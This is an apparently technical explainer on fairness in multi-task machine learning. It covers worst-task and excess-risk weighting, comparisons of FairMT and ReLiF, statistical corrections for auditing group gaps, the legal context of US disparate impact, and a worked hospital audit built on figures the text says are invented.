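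The lookahead method of Michel and colleagues avoids getting stuck on the worst task by estimating how a training step on each task would change every task's loss. Once the worst task has converged, its gradient is zero and no choice of weights can lower its loss. The method then picks the most even weights among those that are equally good for the worst task, so the other tasks keep improving. In the geometric example, it reached the lowest possible loss on the outlier, with lower losses on the other tasks. Averaging the worst k tasks, as described earlier, is simpler but requires guessing how many tasks can't be improved.

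### Excess risk

*Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) replaces each task's loss with its excess risk, the part that training could still remove. Excess risk is the expected loss minus the Bayes error, which even the best possible model would have. Suppose a task with many wrong labels has an error of 0.32 and no model can get below 0.30, while a clean task has an error of 0.15 and could reach 0.05. The noisy task has the larger error, but its excess risk is only 0.02, compared with 0.10 for the clean task. Training on the largest excess risk therefore prioritizes the clean task.

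Nobody knows the Bayes error in advance, so He and colleagues estimate the excess from the gradient g and the curvature h of the loss. With a single parameter, the estimate is g²/(2h). For the loss 0.30 + 2(θ − 1)² at θ = 1.2, the gradient is 0.8 and the curvature is 4, so the estimate is 0.64/8 = 0.08. This is exactly the current loss, 0.38, minus the minimum, 0.30.

A large network has too many parameters to compute curvature exactly, so He et al. approximate it from the sizes of past gradients. They divide each task's estimate by its initial value to put the tasks on a common scale, then update the task weights with the same multiplicative rule as Group DRO. One weakness is that a task stuck at a poor local minimum has a gradient of zero, so it looks as if it has finished training.

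Experiments on the excess-risk method replaced some of one task's training labels with random ones and kept the test labels clean. In one dataset, MultiMNIST, each image combines two handwritten digits, and only the labels of the bottom-right digit were corrupted. Group DRO quickly shifted weight to the noisy task, and accuracy on the clean digit fell as the noise increased. With the excess-risk method, accuracy on the clean digit stayed almost flat.

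Equal weights did nearly as well on MultiMNIST, so avoiding adaptive weights can be a reasonable defence against noise. On Office-Home, however, a collection of 15,500 images with four classification tasks, most adaptive methods beat equal weights under noise. But when the noisy task's labels were completely random, every adaptive method failed except the one based on excess risk.

Choosing task weights on a clean validation set didn't solve the problem either. The method that He and colleagues tested still lost much of its accuracy at high noise levels because the network kept training on the corrupted labels. Choosing fairness weights by gaps on validation data could fail in the same way.

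The noise experiments also matter for *FairMT*, which uses a version of MGDA to weight the prediction losses. MGDA gives more weight to tasks with small gradients, and He and colleagues argue that noisy tasks tend to have them. A task with bad labels could therefore receive a high fairness weight w_t because its gap is large, and a high prediction weight α_t because its gradient is small.

### From excess risk to excess gaps

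The idea does not carry over directly from losses to gaps. A noisy task's lowest possible loss is above zero, but its lowest possible gap is almost always zero, since a model that gives everyone the same answer has equal rates in all groups. The curvature formula has the same problem because, applied to the disparity alone, it would treat the whole gap as removable. Suppose a gap d changes linearly with one parameter at a slope of 1, and the disparity score is d². At d = 0.20 the gradient is 0.4 and the curvature is 2, so the estimated excess is 0.16/4 = 0.04, which is the entire score.

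A useful reference has to account for accuracy, so the developer could train a separate network for each task and find the smallest gap it reaches on validation data with an acceptable error rate. The excess gap is the joint model's gap minus this reference. If the reference is 0.18 on one task and 0.01 on another, joint gaps of 0.20 and 0.08 leave excesses of 0.02 and 0.07, so training would focus on the second task.

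Michel and colleagues tested this kind of subtraction on prediction losses. They trained a language model on about 40 languages, treating each as a task, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Some languages are harder to predict than others, so they also measured how much higher the model's perplexity was on each language than that of a model trained on that language alone.

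| Training | Average perplexity | Worst perplexity | Average excess over separate models | Worst excess over separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 23.9 | 48.7 | 128% | 198% |
| Largest loss | 24.5 | 35.1 | 143% | 287% |
| Largest loss after subtracting that of a separate model | 23.9 | 50.7 | 127% | 169% |
| Lookahead method | 23.6 | 55.5 | 126% | 192% |

Training on the largest loss cut the worst perplexity by 28 per cent and raised the average by only 2.5 per cent. But it made the worst excess over a separately trained model much larger, because it favoured inherently difficult languages over those that are easy to predict. Subtracting the separate model's loss reduced the worst excess but eliminated the improvement in the worst perplexity, and it required 39 additional models. The drop in accuracy in this experiment depended heavily on the score used, but Michel and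 colleagues chose each final model by its average validation loss, so the results may understate what the worst-task methods could achieve.

Subtracting a reference value from a group gap, like dividing the gap by that value, treats existing unfairness as the norm. If the smallest achievable gap is 0.18, a model at that level has an excess gap of zero, but it still misses 18 more of every 100 real positives in one group than in the other. The excess gap can help decide where to focus training, but whether the model is fair enough to use depends on the full gap.

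### A looser tolerance, better data or one task fewer

Limiting the excess gap to 0.02 when the reference is 0.18 is the same as setting a tolerance of 0.20. A developer who does this accepts a looser limit on that task and should say so.

A task's multiplier is the rate at which loosening its limit recovers accuracy. With limits of 0.11, the multiplier is 0.45 on task B and 0.09 on task A, so raising a limit by 0.01 recovers about 0.0045 of accuracy on B but only 0.0009 on A. The exact gains are slightly smaller because each further increase in the limit recovers less accuracy. Loosening B's limit from 0.11 to 0.15 would reduce the total accuracy loss from 0.0243 to 0.0103. The developer can then ask people who know the application whether gaining 1.4 points of accuracy is worth four more missed positives per 100 in the lagging group.

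Better data can reduce the accuracy lost in meeting the original limit. If more examples from the lagging group halved the accuracy lost by closing the gap on B, limits of 0.11 would lower accuracy by 0.0142 instead of 0.0243, almost as little as the summed budget did at first. Training on half of the existing data and then on all of it gives a rough test of whether more data would help. If the validation gap is clearly smaller with the full data, collecting more is promising.

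The case for directing new data to the worst task is strong in reinforcement learning. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026) set a target return for each task and collected more experience on the tasks furthest from their targets. On simulated robots and suites of 10 and 50 manipulation tasks, this gave higher average returns than sampling all tasks equally, mostly because the worst tasks improved. In the test with six robots, their method devoted 40 to 70 per cent of early training to the Ant robot and was the only one to solve both Ant and Humanoid, the two hardest tasks.

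Here worst-task training raised the average, because equal sampling had given easy tasks more data than they needed. Corrado and colleagues also found that collecting more data on a lagging task was more efficient than giving its existing data more weight. A simulator can always produce new experience, but a hospital with 40 examples from a rare group can only reuse them. When tasks conflict, Corrado and colleagues suggest setting lower targets for some of them, which corresponds to a looser tolerance.

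More data with the same labelling errors won't remove a gap that those errors cause. Suppose a model flags 90 per cent of people who are really positive and 5 per cent of people who are really negative, in both groups. If a fifth of the people labelled positive in one group are really negative, the measured true positive rate for that group is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. The apparent gap is 0.17, although the real true positive rate is the same in both groups. Training to close this gap would push the model to flag more people wrongly. Having several experts relabel a sample of each group would reveal the labelling errors.

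Removing a task from the joint model makes sense when it interferes with the others. In the example with s = 1, moving B to its own network would reduce the accuracy lost to the two limits from 0.0324 to 0.0243, but it would require running a second network. The move doesn't by itself make B fairer. If the gap is still unacceptable in the separate network, or if the label has no defensible meaning, the developer should stop predicting that label.

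### The results of FairMT

Hu and colleagues claim that worst-task aggregation, as part of their full method, has no price in accuracy. They tested *FairMT* on three benchmarks:

- 29 facial attributes from CelebA, with groups defined by age and by gender.
- The 17 facial-behaviour tasks described earlier, with groups defined by age, gender and race.
- Nine tasks on online comments, by their count, including yes-or-no labels such as "insult" and a numerical toxicity score. Groups are defined by the sexual orientation, religion or race that a comment concerns.

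The baselines are ordinary MGDA, which has no fairness term, and a version of MGDA that limits the mean disparity over tasks. Each cell below gives accuracy and then equalized odds disparity, both in per cent.

| Tasks and groups | MGDA | MGDA with a limit on the mean | *FairMT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA attributes, by age | 87.7 / 11.4 | 76.9 / 7.7 | 88.4 / 3.4 |
| CelebA attributes, by gender | 87.7 / 22.5 | 74.6 / 17.8 | 88.1 / 6.4 |
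| Facial expressions, by age | 59.5 / 23.4 | 51.4 / 19.9 | 60.6 / 9.9 |
| Facial muscle movements, by age | 81.3 / 19.1 | 62.0 / 16.5 | 81.6 / 8.8 |
| Labels on comments, by sexual orientation | 87.1 / 14.3 | 81.9 / 11.8 | 87.7 / 5.5 |

*FairMT* is both the fairest and the most accurate in every row. Hu and colleagues describe this as better fairness "without incurring utility trade-off". In some of their other results it predicts slightly less well, though the losses are small compared with the reductions in disparity. With groups defined by religion, its accuracy on the comment labels was 83.8 per cent, compared with 84.1 for MGDA. On the toxicity score, its concordance correlation, which measures agreement between predictions and true values, was 71.1, compared with 72.0. Its concordance correlation was also slightly lower on the emotion ratings with age groups.

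A model that can become both fairer and more accurate was not Pareto optimal. The results therefore suggest that MGDA had left room for improvement on these data. They don't show that the model could keep getting fairer without losing accuracy once that room is used up. To measure any loss of accuracy, Hu and colleagues would have to tighten the limit ε step by step and report the accuracy at each level, but the main tables give only one setting per method.

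When Ding and colleagues held every method to the same tolerance on clinical benchmarks, fairness still reduced predictive performance, and ordinary task-balancing methods were sometimes fairer than their own. On a benchmark of indoor images, their method greatly reduced unfairness and remained competitive in performance. These results don't directly test the claim by Hu and colleagues, because they measure individual fairness across tasks, but they give reason to expect the loss in performance to vary between datasets.

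### What the FairMT comparison cannot show

In the table, limiting the mean seems to reduce accuracy sharply. By gender on CelebA, it lowered accuracy by 13.1 points and disparity by only 4.7 points. GradNorm, which has no fairness term, reached an accuracy of 84.8 per cent with a disparity of 19.4. The baseline that limits the mean was ten points less accurate than GradNorm, and its disparity was 1.6 points lower.

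Averaging is unlikely to be the cause of the baseline's lower accuracy. Ideal training under a limit on the mean would find the lowest prediction loss among all models that meet the limit. If the published disparities are averages over tasks, the *FairMT* model easily meets the baseline's limit and is also 13.5 points more accurate, so ideal training of the baseline should have found a model at least roughly as good. A small difference could arise because accuracy doesn't follow the training loss exactly and the training scores differ from the reported gaps. But a difference of 13.5 points must come largely from something other than averaging, such as the tuning or how each method balances its prediction losses. *FairMT* uses its head-aware approximation for this, and the baseline uses ordinary MGDA.

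The earlier test on a muscle movement and emotional arousal, the only ablation in the main text, doesn't separate these effects either. It also has only two tasks, so a severe gap is unlikely to be hidden among many small ones.

The main tables also don't report the worst task separately. If the 3.4 per cent disparity by age on CelebA is an average over 29 tasks, it could come from 28 tasks at 2 per cent and one at about 43, although the aggregator should make such an extreme case unlikely. The tables don't report variation between repeated runs either, so accuracy gains of 0.3 to 0.7 points are hard to interpret.

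*FairMT*'s accuracy on CelebA is 88.4 per cent in the age results and 88.1 per cent in the gender results, which suggests that Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each attribute. If so, the figures don't show that one model can be fair by age and gender at once. The paper gives its implementation settings and a more detailed analysis in appendices. No revised version or independent replication appears to have settled these questions.

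### Comparisons that change only the aggregator

A fair test of how much accuracy worst-task aggregation loses would change only the sum to a maximum, keeping the disparity scores, the balancing of prediction losses and the tuning effort the same. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this for gaps between groups across several tasks. The nearest evidence comes from related problems.

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compares three aggregators in one procedure for training language models to reflect the opinions of different groups. Each group scores the model's answers, and training uses the average score, the lowest score or an adaptive combination. The adaptive combination gives more weight to groups with lower past scores. If two groups have averaged 0.8 and 0.6, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88.

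Srewa and colleagues report that averaging the groups' scores served the worst-off groups poorly, while using the minimum helped those groups but reduced overall alignment. The adaptive version raised the worst group's score by up to 28 per cent over the average and had a higher overall score than the minimum in most settings, which supports smoothing the maximum. But the scores in both training and evaluation came from a model that predicts each group's survey answers, so its errors affect both. The study also measures how well each group fares on one kind of task, so it has no gaps to combine across tasks.

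Some of the apparent accuracy loss from using a maximum may come from the training algorithm. The guarantees for methods such as Group DRO apply to the average of all models visited during training. Liu and colleagues found that this average can perform poorly overall because it includes early models that later ones beat on every objective. Their method drops each dominated model and transfers its weight to the models that dominate it. This kept the same theoretical guarantee and gave much better solutions in their experiments. Developers comparing a sum with a maximum should therefore also check how each procedure selects its final model.

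Fairness gained by giving up accuracy can also shrink on new data. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) compares minimax training with other ways of weighting groups on a single task. All the methods were less fair on test data than on training data, and demographic parity worsened notably under minimax training.

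## Checking a finished model task by task

Disparity scores from training don't show whether a finished model is fair, because they come from small batches of examples that the network has already seen. A developer needs an audit on new data:

1. Set the tolerance for every task before seeing any results, and write down the fairness criterion, the groups and the decision thresholds.
2. Take a test sample that played no part in training, tuning or deciding when to stop. Keep part of it in reserve.
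3. For every task and group, report the true and false positive rates (or the average error, if the task predicts a quantity), with the number of people behind each figure and an interval for its uncertainty.
4. State the worst task and the worst-served group beside the average over tasks.
5. Compare each group's rates with those of an untreated model, meaning the same network trained without a fairness term.
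6. Measure the worst task again on the reserved sample.
7. Mark each task as passing, failing or undecided.

A full report on 29 tasks, with two groups and two rates, contains 116 figures, so the worst results belong at the top. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, ranks subgroups by both the size of their disparity and its statistical significance, and displays those with the highest combined rank. The average still describes the typical task, but reporting it alone leaves out the worst task, as *FairMT*'s main tables do. The comparison with an untreated model is meant to catch levelling down, which a table of gaps can't show.

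### Fixing the tolerance first

A developer who has already seen the results can pick tolerances that the preferred model meets. Automatic procedures can have the same effect unintentionally, as they did when each method compared by Ding and colleagues set its own tolerance.

Their audit converts every task's output to a score between 0 and 1. It then draws a case x from task i and a case y from task j, and computes

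max(0, |p_i(x) − p_j(y)| − δ),

where p_i and p_j are the scores and δ is the tolerance. The final figure, which they call bias, is the average over sampled cases and pairs of tasks. On MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, the tolerances that four methods would have set for themselves ranged from 0.275 to 0.416. A difference of 0.45 between two predictions adds 0.175 to the total at the tightest of these tolerances and only 0.034 at the loosest.

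Ding and colleagues prove that changing the tolerance by some amount changes the bias by at most that amount. Two methods can therefore swap places only if their biases under a common tolerance differ by no more than the combined shift in their tolerances. This does little to rule out such swaps here, because the loosest tolerance is 0.14 above the common value of 0.275, while the biases of six methods at that common value all lie between 0.19 and 0.25.

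Rankings did change on eICU, another intensive-care database. When all seven methods used the same tolerance, CATS moved from last place to first and GradNorm from sixth to third, while Ban and Ji's FairGrad dropped from first to second. The new order is not certain either, because CATS and FairGrad had biases of 0.300 and 0.307, and each varied by about 0.007 across only three runs.

Ding and colleagues recommend a single tolerance for each dataset. To set it, the developer chooses a reference model and a set of reference pairs, measures the distance between the two members of each pair, and takes a high value from the resulting list. With 99 distances, for example, a new pair of the same kind will exceed the 75th smallest at most a quarter of the time. The developer then checks every method with the same tolerance and sampling procedure, using 4,096 sampled pairs of cases for each pair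 of tasks, and reports method-specific tolerances only as a diagnostic.

Their own method, ReLiF, adds a penalty on differences between predictions and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. The table compares ReLiF with some of the other methods under fixed tolerances. Performance is the normalised score on each model's worst task, and higher is better.

| Data | Method | Worst-task performance | Bias |
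|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor images (NYUv2) | FairGrad | 0.477 | 0.214 |
| Indoor images (NYUv2) | ReLiF | 0.482 | 0.006 |
| MIMIC-III | GradNorm | 0.633 | 0.193 |
| MIMIC-III | FairGrad | 0.658 | 0.231 |
| MIMIC-III | ReLiF | 0.655 | 0.224 |
| eICU | CATS | 0.613 | 0.300 |
| eICU | ReLiF | 0.614 | 0.316 |

ReLiF nearly eliminated the measured bias on the indoor images, where FairGrad was second best. ReLiF did not lead on the clinical datasets. GradNorm had the lowest bias on MIMIC-III but did worse on its weakest task, and ReLiF came fifth of seven methods on eICU.

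These figures measure individual fairness across tasks, not gaps between women and men, and the procedure draws its cases at random without checking that they are similar. The bias is an average over pairs of tasks, so a developer who uses it should also report the worst pair. A developer who divides each group gap by a tolerance, as suggested earlier, should likewise use the same tolerances for every model in the comparison.

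### Why the worst measured gap is too large

Suppose a model has 20 tasks and no true gap on any of them. The test set has 200 real positives per group on each task, and the true positive rate is 0.8 everywhere. The standard error of each measured gap is then

√(0.8 × 0.2/200 + 0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.04.

A single measured gap will average about 0.03 in absolute value. The largest of 20 independent gaps will average about 0.09, because taking the maximum selects the task with the largest error.

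| Independent tasks | Average size of the worst measured gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.11 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, this perfectly fair model would seem to break the limit on at least one task in 99 per cent of audits. The bias is smaller when errors on different tasks are correlated, as they often are when the same people appear in every task. It also nearly disappears when one task's true gap is much larger than the others'. If one task had a true gap of 0.20 and the rest had none, the worst measured gap would average about 0.20, so subtracting 0.09 from every worst gap would be wrong.

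The same bias affects comparisons among groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the gap between the highest and lowest rates. In simulations, all six exaggerated the differences. When 5,000 people were split evenly among more groups, each group became smaller and the exaggeration grew. A developer could wrongly conclude that a model treats 40 language groups less equally than 15 age groups only because there are more language groups. If ten groups each have 50 real positives and a true rate of 0.8, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 0.17 on average.

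Lum and colleagues give an exact correction for one summary, the variance of the rates across groups. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups' rates. Subtracting the second term removes the bias. In the example with ten groups, this term is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032, which is also the average measured variance, so the corrected value averages zero.

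Intervals need more care. The bootstrap, a common way to get them, draws many new samples from the test data and recalculates the summary each time. Each redraw adds sampling error to the error already in the data, so the correction has to cover both. For a group with n people and a true rate of p, the total is

2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²,

or about 0.0063 in the example. Lum and colleagues tested this double correction in four simulated settings with 100 groups. Nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true variance in 93.0 to 99.7 per cent of trials. Without any correction, they contained it in at most 15.4 per cent, and in two settings they never did. A bootstrap of the worst gap has a similar problem. In the example with 20 fair tasks, the worst gap in a redrawn sample would average about 0.12, even further from the true value of zero than the original 0.09.

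The correction changed the conclusion on the UCI-Adult census data. Lum and colleagues trained an income classifier and compared its true positive rates across five race groups and eight age groups. The smallest age group had about 15 people, or 0.1 per cent of the test set. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by race and by age, but the corrected ones included zero.

Variance is useful for checking whether the groups differ at all, but it can hide one badly served group. If 39 groups have the same rate and one has a rate 0.20 lower, the standard deviation across groups is only 0.03, so the audit still needs the individual rates.

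### Separating real failures from chance

An ordinary 95 per cent interval for a gap extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. If 20 independent tasks have no true gap, at least one of their intervals will exclude zero in 64 per cent of audits. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For 20 tasks, each interval then has a level of 99.75 per cent and extends 3.02 standard errors either side, so a standard error of 0.04 gives ±0.12 instead of ±0.08. The number of comparisons should include every group and rate that could have produced an alarm.

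The Bonferroni correction is valid when tasks are correlated, but its intervals can be wider than necessary. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes an alternative by Cherian and Candès, who use a bootstrap to get performance bounds that hold for many subpopulations at once.

A task fails if its interval, adjusted for the number of tasks, lies entirely beyond the tolerance. Without the adjustment, a model with many tasks would have many chances of a false alarm. A task passes if its ordinary interval lies entirely within the tolerance, and it is undecided if neither condition holds. Declaring that the whole model passes requires no adjustment, because if one task is really over its limit, the model can pass only when that task's interval is wrong, and adding other tasks doesn't make this more likely.

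The reserved sample gives a second check on the worst task. In the example with 20 fair tasks, the worst task stood out only because of sampling error, which a new sample won't repeat. If the first sample favoured men by 0.09, the gap in the new one will average zero. An ordinary confidence interval is enough here, because the developer chose the task before looking at the new sample. However, reserving half of the data raises the standard error in the first half from 0.04 to 0.057. The check also doesn't show that the chosen task is truly the worst, so it makes sense to re-measure the two or three tasks with the largest gaps and adjust for two or three comparisons instead of 20.

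Extra data improves the estimate of a fairness gap most when it comes from the smallest group. Suppose one group has 2,000 actual positives, another has 50, and the true positive rate is near 0.8 in both. The standard error of the gap between the two rates is 0.057. Doubling the large group barely changes it, while doubling the small group lowers it to 0.041. A developer with a fixed labeling budget therefore gets a more precise estimate by spending it mainly on the small group.

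Very small groups also need different formulas for uncertainty. If a model finds all 12 positives in a group, the usual standard error is zero, as if the estimate were certain, but an exact 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.74 to 1. Similarly, *meval* uses a separate method for the area under the ROC curve in groups of 50 or fewer, because the standard one gives unreliable intervals there.

Auditors who ignore this uncertainty mistake random variation in some groups for unfairness and overlook small but real disparities in large groups, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that the data can confirm. For a positive gap, this is the lower end of its interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. A gap of 0.03 with an interval from 0.02 to 0.04 contributes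 0.02, while a gap of 0.20 with an interval from −0.04 to 0.44 contributes nothing.

That rule is good at preventing false alarms, but a low score is weak evidence of fairness. A group can contribute zero because the model treats it well or because the test set has too few of its members to confirm a gap. The score is also a mean over subgroups, so many zeros can make one confirmed gap look small. Marking groups with too few members as undecided shows where evidence is missing.

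### A fair total and an unfair step

US employment law has dealt with a similar question. In 1978, Connecticut gave a written test to state employees who wanted permanent posts as supervisors, and excluded anyone who failed from further consideration. Of the candidates who took it, 26 of 48 Black candidates (54.17 per cent) and 206 of 259 white candidates (79.54 per cent) passed. The state later promoted 22.9 per cent of the Black candidates and 13.5 per cent of the white candidates, and argued that this overall result was a complete defence. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Connecticut et al. v. Teal et al* (1982), rejected the argument by five votes to four. The majority held that the law protects individuals, so promoting other Black candidates didn't make up for excluding those who failed the test. The state could still defend the test by showing that it was related to the job. The parallel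 with a summed budget is closest when a single prediction can deny someone an opportunity, as the test did, and looser when a decision-maker weighs several predictions together.

The ruling still stands, but federal enforcement against practices with unequal effects, known as disparate impact, has weakened. An April 2025 executive order told agencies to give such cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the federal hiring guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion would limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It also treats actions taken to alter racial balance as intentional discrimination, which could create legal risk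 for employers who train hiring models with race-based penalties. It doesn't amend the statute or end private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The guidelines are the source of the four-fifths rule mentioned earlier as a possible tolerance, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the National Law Review reported that no final rule had yet appeared.

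### A worked audit

Suppose a hospital audits a model with four yes-or-no tasks. Before testing, it sets a tolerance of 0.05 for the gap in true positive rate on each task, which gives a summed budget of 0.20. The figures below are invented. The numbers in brackets are counts of actual positive cases, and the adjusted intervals allow for four comparisons.

| Task | Rate, women | Rate, men | Men minus women | 95% interval | Adjusted interval | Result |
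|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.81 (900) | 0.82 (900) | 0.01 | −0.026 to 0.046 | −0.036 to 0.056 | Pass |
| Long stay | 0.88 (2,000) | 0.87 (2,000) | −0.01 | −0.030 to 0.010 | −0.036 to 0.016 | Pass |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.70 (600) | 0.84 (600) | 0.14 | 0.093 to 0.187 | 0.080 to 0.200 | Fail |
| Heart failure | 0.77 (200) | 0.80 (300) | 0.03 | −0.044 to 0.104 | −0.064 to 0.124 | Undecided |

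The absolute gaps add up to 0.19, which is within the summed budget, and their average of 0.0475 is below the tolerance. Yet the model misses 14 more of every 100 deteriorating patients among women than among men, and the whole adjusted interval lies above 0.05. On a reserved sample of the same size, the rates are 0.71 and 0.83. The interval for this gap of 0.12 runs from 0.073 to 0.167, which confirms the failure.

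The hospital then compares the rates with those of the untreated model on the same patients.

| Task | Women, untreated | Women, audited | Men, untreated | Men, audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Long stay | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Heart failure | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Fairness training reduced the total gap from 0.29 to 0.19 but hardly changed the gap on deterioration. On long stays, it lowered the rate for men by five points without raising the rate for women. This levelling down was also unnecessary, because the gap before fairness training was 0.04, already within the tolerance.

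The hospital should hold back the deterioration predictions and retrain the model with a separate limit of 0.05 on each task. Training would then focus on reducing unfairness in the deterioration predictions instead of the long-stay predictions. The hospital should also check the false positive rates.

The hospital needs more data before anyone can call the heart failure predictions fair. If the measured gap stayed at 0.03, it would need about 3,240 real positives in each group to bring the whole interval below 0.05. While it collects more cases, it may have to use the predictions provisionally and mark the fairness result as undecided.

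Retraining changes the shared encoder, so the new model needs its own audit of all four tasks, using patients who were not part of this one. If the deterioration task still fails, the remaining options, described earlier, are better data, a separate network, a looser tolerance that is openly stated, or dropping the task.
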